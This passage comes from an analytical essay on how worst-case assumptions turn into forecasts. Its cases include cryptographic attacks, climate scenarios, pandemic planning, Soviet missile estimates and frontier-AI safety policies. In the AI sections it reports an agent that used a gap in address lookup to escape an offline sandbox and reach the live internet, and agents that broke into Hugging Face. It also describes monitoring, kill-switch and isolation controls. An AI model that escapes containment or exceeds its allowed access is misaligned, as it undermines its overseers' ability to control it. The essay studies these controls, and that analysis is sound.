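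2B ≤ (m × s mod n) < 3B

where B is a number that depends only on the length of n. Each success narrows the range in which m can lie.

Bleichenbacher cautiously estimated that about one made-up text in 360,000 passes, so the attacker needs about 1.1 million messages to get the first few successes. The attacker can then choose s so well that about 11 messages are enough to halve the range, and halving it 1,024 times takes only about 11,000 more. In Bleichenbacher's tests against a server he had simulated, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million messages. A colleague checked three real servers and found that two leaked enough information for the attack to work.

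Designers who had taken the theoretical attacker seriously already had defenses. A new version of the RSA standard used a scheme from 1994 that resists the attack. *A Practical Public Key Cryptosystem Provably Secure against Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (Cramer and Shoup, 1998), published in March 1998, described a fairly efficient system with a proof of security against this attacker. Others patched the old format, with poor results. *20 years of Bleichenbacher attacks* (Boyle, 2019) found that the attack was still hard to defend against two decades later.

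This is a strong example for the design position. The theorists who defined the attacker didn't have to foresee that servers would leak information through error messages, because their proofs covered every use of a decryption device. But it is also the example people tend to remember. Cryptographers have proved systems secure against many attackers who never appeared, and few people write about those cases.

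### Two years of review and sixty hours

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped manage the project.

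The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but didn't know whether anyone could find one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that results like this are very easy to check, since anyone can run the code against a weak version and see whether it recovers the key.

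HAWK's designers were pessimistic about the attacker's computer but more optimistic about the attacker's mathematics. The second assumption was wrong, and the attack doesn't need a quantum computer. Even with better mathematics, an attacker can't practically break larger HAWK keys. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but larger keys would remove much of what made HAWK attractive. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) reports that HAWK's team withdrew the scheme, and considers this a success for the review process. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the flaw did no damage, but the process had missed it for two years.

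Anthropic's other result that day assumed a far stronger attacker without confusing anyone. It speeds up an attack on a shortened version of AES, which has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the 10 in the full version. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attacker must first persuade the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages of the attacker's choice, which nobody could do. Cryptographers study such attacks to measure a cipher's safety margin, and they publish the number of messages next to the result, so readers can see at once that it isn't a forecast of a break-in.

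### Preparing for a quantum computer

A large quantum computer could break most public-key encryption in minutes by solving the mathematical problems behind it. No such machine exists. In June 2026, APNIC's *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* noted that quantum computers could run the relevant method only on tiny numbers such as 35. Keys in real use have 2,048 binary digits or more.

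In April 2016, NIST set out a plan in its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* and told agencies to prepare for a quantum computer able to break encryption, even though one might be 20 years away. Deploying the existing public-key systems had taken almost 20 years, so the work had to start immediately (Route Fifty, 2016). Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. If replacing a system takes 15 years and its data must stay secret for another 10, its owners need to start 25 years before the machine arrives. With the machine 20 years away, owners starting in 2016 would already have been five years late.

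This reasoning does use a forecast, though a rough one is enough. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein made a more exact one. Bernstein (2026) recalled in a post that in 2023 he had given a 50 per cent chance that a secret quantum computer would break 2,048-bit RSA by 2029, and a 50 per cent chance that a public one would do so by 2032. He added that forecasters often wrongly ignore improvements in algorithms. Estimates of the machine's required size support his point, having fallen from tens of millions of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) to about 10,000 in a few years, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

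On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now used online (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics of the methods, so fixing the software that runs them wouldn't help. They don't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematical principles. The companies have told the US government about the flaws and are withholding their methods.

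Ten years of preparing for a quantum computer had therefore produced replacement standards, and plans for adopting them, that people could use against an AI's discoveries. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, describes the response as speeding up a migration already under way. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish their migrations in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US government had already brought its deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards.

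This was partly luck. NIST chose new mathematics because quantum computers threatened the old kind, and the AI models happened to find weaknesses in the old kind too. They might have found weaknesses in the new kind instead, and one model partly did. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic": even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. But the group expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic has become somewhat less confident that the mathematics will remain secure in the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the same results and remains confident in its standards.

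CIRG recommends continuing the move, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another. An attacker then has to break both schemes in a combination, but as with Coral's seven hidden keys, this helps only to the extent that one discovery wouldn't break both. CIRG therefore wants diverse designs even if they are less efficient. NIST (2016) had also stressed the ability to swap schemes. That advice has held up better than any particular guess about the attacker because it is useful whoever finds the next weakness.

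The December announcements also show that a planning instruction can be separate from an estimate. US agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" but still asked industry to upgrade quickly. Readers wanted an estimate too, and had to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the NSA's list of algorithms that one common family, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst replied that the NSA's earlier guidance already favoured the alternatives, so the list might mean nothing new. Outsiders can't settle this while the methods stay secret. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that people panic without solid information, and that panic is an expensive way to upgrade computer systems. The two engineers still agree about what to do.

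### A climate scenario becomes "business as usual"

Climate scientists did come to treat a worst case as a forecast. Around 2010, research teams prepared four standard pathways for greenhouse gases so that different climate models could simulate the same futures. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. Its emissions were higher than those in about 90 per cent of the published scenarios without climate policy, but that ranking does not give the probability that the world will follow any of them.

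A very high pathway like RCP8.5 is useful in research because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. But the other three pathways all assumed some climate policy, so anyone who wanted to show a future without such policy tended to pick RCP8.5. Scientists and journalists began to call it "business as usual", a phrase its creators had also used. Readers could easily take the phrase to mean the future they should expect.

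In a 2020 *Nature* article, *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely one. RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, but global coal use was no longer growing quickly. They thought policies at the time would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They also wanted scenario builders to say how likely each pathway was. They accepted that lower emissions could still cause severe warming if the climate proved very sensitive or if warming soils and forests released more carbon.

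Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 was the best match for emissions up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on how the team had counted land-use emissions. Fossil fuel emissions, which drive most of the difference between the pathways later on, were already lower than in RCP8.5.

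Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the newest scenario set for the next round of international model comparisons, agree with the critics on emissions. Their highest scenario is lower than RCP8.5, and they call the old top level implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. This doesn't prove that RCP8.5 was a bad assumption in 2010. It described a world without climate policy, and nobody can observe how much coal people would have burned if countries hadn't adopted any.

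### Britain's reasonable worst cases

British emergency planners use a "reasonable worst case", meaning a severe version of a disaster that excludes the wildest possibilities. In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the government published one for the health service. It supposed that 30 per cent of the population would fall ill and that up to 0.35 per cent of those would die. With about 62 million people, this gives

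62,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 65,000 deaths

The worst-case assumption was meant to make sure hospitals had enough beds, drugs and staff. Newspapers accurately reported that 65,000 people could die, but a reader would not have learned how unlikely the government thought that was.

Dame Deirdre Hine's official review of the pandemic, published in 2010, recorded 457 deaths. The worst case was about 140 times higher. A study led by the chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, estimated that about 0.026 per cent of people who fell ill in England had died, so the assumed death rate was about 13 times too high. Most of the remaining difference, a factor of about ten, arose because far fewer people fell ill than the planners had assumed.

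A worst case should usually be higher than the outcome, so the gap doesn't by itself show a mistake. If planners prepare for a pandemic so bad that only one in 100 would be worse, they should expect to over-prepare 99 times in 100. It matters more that the planners revised the figure as evidence came in, to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. Hine judged the response proportionate and effective, although it had cost about £1.2 billion.

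On 31 October 2020, the prime minister announced a second Covid lockdown for England, and his scientific advisers showed a chart of several groups' projections of deaths if nothing changed. The highest projection exceeded 4,000 deaths a day in December. Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor of medicine, and others pointed out that this projection was weeks old and already wrong, since it implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, about four times the actual number. The UK Statistics Authority criticised the government for using figures without publishing the information behind them in time.

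Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told MPs that modellers had produced the chart to help update the reasonable worst case, and said he regretted it if that hadn't been clear. People took the chart as a reason for the lockdown because it accompanied the lockdown announcement. The projection turned out to be wrong for November. Its December figures can't be tested, because they assumed nothing would change and the lockdown was a change.

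In August 2020 the BBC reported a less famous figure, a government planning scenario with about 85,000 Covid deaths in the UK over the coming winter, again as a reasonable worst case. This time, official counts for that period came to roughly that number or somewhat more, depending on how officials defined a Covid death. Anyone who had learned from swine flu to divide such figures by 140 would have expected only about 600 deaths.

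### Counting Soviet missiles

Military planners have reason to prepare for a stronger enemy than they expect, because they may not be able to build more weapons once a war starts. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on estimates of Soviet forces at the CIA, accepted this, but his 1984 essay *Worst-Case Assumptions: Uses, Abuses and Consequences* is about what happens when worst-case assumptions replace estimates of what the other side has and intends.

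The "missile gap" is the best-known example. In 1958 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years of deploying its first ten. This was an estimate of what Soviet factories were able to build if the leadership made it a priority. Journalists and politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his presidential campaign, warned that a gap was coming or had come. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. Later evidence suggested that there had been four.

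In 1976 the CIA invited outside critics, known as Team B, to write a rival estimate. Team B thought the agency had been too optimistic about Soviet intentions. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. Team B also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that this might mean the Soviet Union had already deployed one, a claim that no observation could count against. In a 2003 volume on the CIA's record, Garthoff concluded that nearly all of Team B's corrections were wrong and that all of them made the threat look greater.

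American estimates were also sometimes too low. Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that Pentagon forecasts during the 1960s had mostly predicted too few Soviet missiles. The missile gap had embarrassed the agencies, and they may have overcorrected. Team B was partly a reaction to those low forecasts, so each mistake helped cause the next. Adding a safety margin to an estimate makes this pattern harder to notice, because nobody can tell afterwards how much of the error came from the evidence and how much from the margin.

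### The one per cent rule

Vice President Dick Cheney stated an extreme version of worst-case planning in November 2001, after officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden, according to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that this was not about analysis.

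If we take Cheney at his word, he was proposing a design assumption, since he attached a probability to the threat and didn't claim it was higher. But treating an unlikely threat as certain leads to bad decisions about responses. Suppose a response costs 50 and would prevent a loss of 1,000. At a 1 per cent probability it saves only 10 on average, so it isn't worth the cost, but someone following Cheney's rule would choose it anyway. If the loss were 100,000, the response would save 1,000 on average and be worth the cost without the rule. The rule therefore changes the decision only when the response costs more than it saves on average. It also can't be used to rank threats, since a 1 per cent danger and a 60 per cent danger of the same size get the same response.

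It is hard to keep telling people that something is unlikely while acting as though it were certain. In a speech in August 2002, Cheney stated as fact that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion of Iraq, American inspectors found no stockpiles. Suskind presents the rule as a guide to much of what the administration did, but it can't fully explain this error, because intelligence agencies had also concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. As for the original threat, there is no public evidence that al-Qaeda ever obtained a nuclear weapon, which is the likely outcome if the chance really was 1 per cent.

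### Why some assumptions drifted

| Assumption | Probability attached | Who passed it on | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen-ciphertext attacker | None | Cryptographers | By attacking real servers |
| Quantum computer that breaks RSA | Rough dates from NIST, percentages from some forecasters | Standards bodies and security agencies | By following progress in hardware and algorithms |
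| RCP8.5 | None, only a rank among scenarios | Scientists and journalists | Against yearly emissions, though policy changed the conditions |
| Swine flu, 65,000 deaths | None in the headline figure | Health officials, then newspapers | Against case and death counts within months |
| Covid, 4,000 deaths a day | None | Scientific advisers on television | Only until the lockdown |
| 500 Soviet missiles | "Could", without a number | Intelligence agencies, then politicians | By satellite, about three years later |
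| One per cent rule | 1 per cent | Cheney, through Suskind | Hardly at all |

The lack of a probability doesn't fully explain why worst-case assumptions became forecasts, since the chosen-ciphertext attacker never had one and nobody turned it into a forecast. Cryptographers' assumptions also rarely contain a figure that would make a headline. A number of deaths or missiles is easy to repeat without its conditions, and the people repeating it often had a use for it, such as winning an election or explaining a lockdown. Attaching a probability doesn't prevent the problem if the rule tells everyone to ignore it, as the one per cent rule did.

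How long a mistaken assumption lasted depended most on how soon people could check it. Swine flu planners corrected theirs in three months because doctors were counting cases. Belief in the missile gap lasted until satellites could photograph launch sites. Cryptographers go further and pay people to look for evidence against their assumptions. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny, rather than from an absence of attacks. A superintelligence is more like the Soviet missiles before the satellites than like swine flu, because people have to estimate its powers without anything to count.

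We can't tell from these cases how often people come to treat worst cases as forecasts, or how often worst cases come true. These cases are famous because something went wrong or proved surprising, while nobody has written the history of thousands of flood plans and spare generators. To estimate these rates, a researcher could take every reasonable worst-case scenario in Britain's National Risk Register since the first edition in 2008, note how officials and newspapers described it, and compare the scenario with what happened. The study would still cover only disasters that governments already knew how to describe.

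## How worst cases are used to make decisions about AI

AI companies have to decide whether to train or release a model before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Forecasters can't give them a probability that everyone accepts, and no company can meet the Omni Test, which requires showing that a model would stay safe if it were omnipotent. Companies have therefore written rules for acting while they are unsure, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work for safety reasons.

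### Safeguards for a danger that may be absent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic was concerned that the model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required the safeguards if a model had reached a certain level of ability, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below that level.

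Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer applies a safeguard until it has evidence that the danger is absent, without asserting that the danger is present. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if its true ability score is 70 or more, and a model scores 60 on a test with an error of plus or minus 15 points. The company would turn the safeguards on because the true score could be as high as 75, whereas a company that waited for proof of danger would leave them off. If the model still scored 60 on a better test with an error of 5 points, the company could turn the safeguards off again.

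Schneier complained that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance. This rule instead penalizes it, because the developer has to pay for safeguards until its tests improve. But some abilities may be so hard to measure that no test ever rules them out, and the safeguards would then stay on every new model whether or not they helped.

Anthropic limited the burden of its safeguards by specifying the attacker, much as a cryptographer would. It designed them to resist skilled groups that don't work for a government. The safeguards are meant to block methods that would reliably extract long stretches of weapons advice, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. The company also restricted how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, during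 which the company might notice.

The decision did involve a forecast. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing for the safeguards when its previous model didn't need them, because it expected the next models to be more likely to need them. A forecast that a threshold is getting closer is much easier to defend than a forecast of catastrophe, since the company can compare each model with the last.

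Herley found that security precautions accumulate because no observation can justify dropping one. Anthropic, however, said that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the search for danger should be honest enough that "it could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

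*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* raises a problem with how Anthropic applied its rule. In 2023 the company promised to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, its policy had no public definition of ASL-4, yet the company said it had ruled out that the model needed that level. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise. Even so, outsiders couldn't check the company's conclusion without a public definition of ASL-4.

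Other developers have similar policies (METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve), but they word the trigger differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to models that "reach" a threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Read literally, this requires a finding that the danger is present, but OpenAI has often acted sooner. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that threshold. That December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though each new model could pose a high risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a similar effect because it uses an alert threshold, which is meant to be triggered before a model reaches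 the dangerous level.

### OpenAI's two pauses

A company may stop work because of something that has happened, because of a forecast, or as a precaution that it would take without either. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August 2026. The first was an event: its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The second was a precaution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company was developing, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI could not rule this out. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, so the precaution was not a false alarm.

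OpenAI began the September pause because it observed an agent reach the live internet. It had given the agent a search task and an offline copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The harm was slight, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

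A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities keep appearing in ways that are hard to analyse.

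The September incident shows the value and limits of such documents. Yudkowsky's character Coral recommended writing down assumptions as plain factual claims. OpenAI had done that, so it could see which assumption had failed. It could also see that it had correctly assumed monitoring would notice a successful attempt. But writing down the failed assumption hadn't made it true, and the company learned that it was false only because an agent got out.

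日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the monitor detected the agent within 15 minutes, a person began to look three minutes later, and the company stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. In August, OpenAI had told its staff to pause any activity that set off a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is a small-scale "cannot rule out" rule, and it helps only if people follow it quickly.

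The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's new approach. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment methods alone can yet prevent harm. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that it can find gaps before another model does. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and if that system fails, the models stop too.

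Yudkowsky would probably approve of that last feature, since it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. The 35 seconds do depend on that, and he warned against relying on a pause button. OpenAI is designing against a strong adversary here, but one with limits that its engineers can state and test. It can do this without taking a view on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### Anthropic's delay and Microsoft's insider

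In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks as a precaution. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights. Amodei, who announced the delay, wrote that it "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

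Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also objects to treating disaster as having a fixed probability. He compares that view to rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. This is a good objection to a P(doom) that ignores what people do, but a company choosing between a six-week and a six-month delay still needs some idea of how much each would reduce the risk.

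The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate part of this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's research continues during the delay. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. If it did this throughout a period of rapid progress, AI in the group's model would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and would be able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later.

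These figures measure only the time gained. Anthropic said it wanted better security and alignment, and a company could achieve both without postponing anyone's dangerous capabilities. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic fixed in those six weeks to judge whether the delay served its stated purpose.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, puts human control above capability. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies to treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. His advice is a precaution, like a bank requiring two signatures on a large transfer without predicting that any particular manager will steal.

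### Two catastrophes, two policies

These measures mostly restrict what one company's models can do. A government might go further and restrict who can build powerful AI, through licences, export controls or a ban on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies nonproliferation. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that these policies might help contain a superintelligence, but argue that they would worsen other dangers.

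One such danger is concentrated power, since a few companies or governments would control a technology that everyone else depended on. Another is that many products would rely on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the best models closely. A country that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be poorly prepared if someone stole a model's weights.

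They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and carry on. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better defences against known threats and more technical expertise in government. They call these "no regret" policies because the measures would help however AI develops. They also suggest promoting competition and open models, but concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

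An assumption of the worst can therefore support either policy. The losses in this table are invented:

| | A superintelligence escapes control | A small group uses AI to seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI to a few developers | 40 | 80 |
| Let many people have it | 100 | 20 |

A planner who considers only an escaped superintelligence will restrict AI, because the harm score is 40 under restriction and 100 if AI is spread. If the planner considers only a seizure of power, spreading AI is better, with a score of 20 rather than 80. A planner who considers both and uses minimax will restrict AI, because the worst score is 80 under restriction and 100 if AI is spread. But if the planner decides that permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction and changes the 80 to 110, spreading AI becomes the minimax choice. The choice therefore depends on which catastrophes the planner includes and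 how bad the planner judges each one to be.

Amodei and Lifland disagree in much this way. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to align a superintelligence. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race. Both take both dangers seriously, but they disagree partly about how long alignment will take.

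Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid such forecasts by asking for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own main assumptions are wrong. They add that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their no-regret policies meet the first requirement fairly easily, but their recommendation to cautiously promote open models doesn't meet it if a dangerous superintelligence is possible. They can defend that recommendation only by arguing that such a superintelligence is unlikely, or that people would have time to change course. Resilience also requires survivors who can recover, so it protects less well against extinction than against a cyberattack.

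Some policies combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to get advanced AI to people who defend computer systems before attackers can easily obtain it, and to help slow development at the frontier. OpenAI thinks defenders have only a brief advantage. If so, briefly restricting AI to defenders could make society more resilient, but restricting it for everyone would waste that advantage.

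### Gardiner's conditions

A precautionary principle tells people to act against a serious threat before they are certain of it. Critics often object that such a principle would forbid almost everything, including the precautions themselves. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered them in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when people should use minimax, which philosophers usually call maximin. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice, and added a requirement that the threats be realistic:

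1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, and not merely imaginable.

AI probably meets the condition about probabilities, since forecasters disagree so widely about the chance of extinction. The precautionary argument is for people who don't trust the forecasts. Someone who accepts MIRI's forecast of over 90 per cent can't appeal to this condition, but doesn't need to, because at that probability an ordinary comparison of expected harms and benefits already favours stopping.

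The condition about gains is harder to meet. Amodei moved from biology to AI because he hoped AI would help treat major diseases, and a patient with one of them would care a great deal about gains lost to caution. How much people lose depends on how long the caution lasts. A six-week delay postpones a treatment by six weeks at most, but a permanent ban might mean that nobody ever gets it. People could reasonably accept that the first loss is small but deny that the second is.

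Extinction is an outcome that people can hardly accept, but minimax helps only if the cautious option avoids such outcomes. If a worldwide ban could lead to a lasting dictatorship, as some of its critics fear, both banning and not banning have an unacceptable worst case, and Gardiner's argument doesn't favour either. Disconnecting a laboratory's training computers from the internet doesn't raise this problem, since the worst result is some lost time and money.

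Gardiner requires threats to be realistic. This excludes the omnipotent AI of the Omni Test and includes an agent that gets through a gap in a company's network, since that has happened. A superintelligence that defeats humanity falls between these cases, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about whether it is realistic. Gardiner gives no figure for how likely a threat must be to count, so applying his rule still requires a rough forecast, as Good's test for minimax does.

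Together, the conditions support short delays and isolating training runs much better than they support a permanent ban. They also support temporary restrictions better than restrictions with no plan for lifting them.

### Safeguards that need no agreed probability

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a safeguard if it is cheap enough. Suppose a safeguard costs c a year and removes a fraction r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L. It is worth buying when the yearly probability p of the catastrophe satisfies

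p > c / (r × L)

A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of losing $100 trillion is worth buying if the annual risk of that loss without it is above 0.002 per cent. $100 trillion is about a year of the world's output, and far too low a figure for extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate for extinction caused by AI works out at roughly 0.005 per cent a year, and the median AI expert's at about 0.04 per cent. Both should buy the safeguard, although their forecasts differ by a factor of eight. Only someone who put the risk lower still, as many superforecasters did, could reject it.

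People with different forecasts would disagree again about costlier policies. If a restriction cost $1 trillion a year and halved the risk, p would have to exceed 2 per cent a year to justify the cost, far above both medians. Someone who shares MIRI's forecast would still accept the restriction. The threshold for p also depends on r. If the $1 billion safeguard removed only 1 per cent of the risk, p would have to be above 0.1 per cent, and neither median forecaster should pay for it.

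Raising L lowers the threshold. Some people think the loss of all future generations would be infinite, and if L is infinite, any safeguard that reduces the risk at all is worth any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that calculations with infinite values tend to produce absurd results. Here, the same reasoning would justify any policy with some chance of preventing a different infinite loss, including policies that contradict each other.

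AI companies rarely publish what their safeguards cost, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. That is a large expense for a company with many models, though small compared with the cost of stopping. In September the monitor caught an agent that had got past the company's other barriers. OpenAI didn't need to settle on a probability of AI catastrophe to decide that monitoring was worth the expense.

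Safeguards that are cheap individually can be expensive together. A hundred measures that each added 1 per cent to a company's original costs would double them. A developer that kept adopting precautions because they were cheap would eventually have to choose between them, and would then need to know which threats were more likely.
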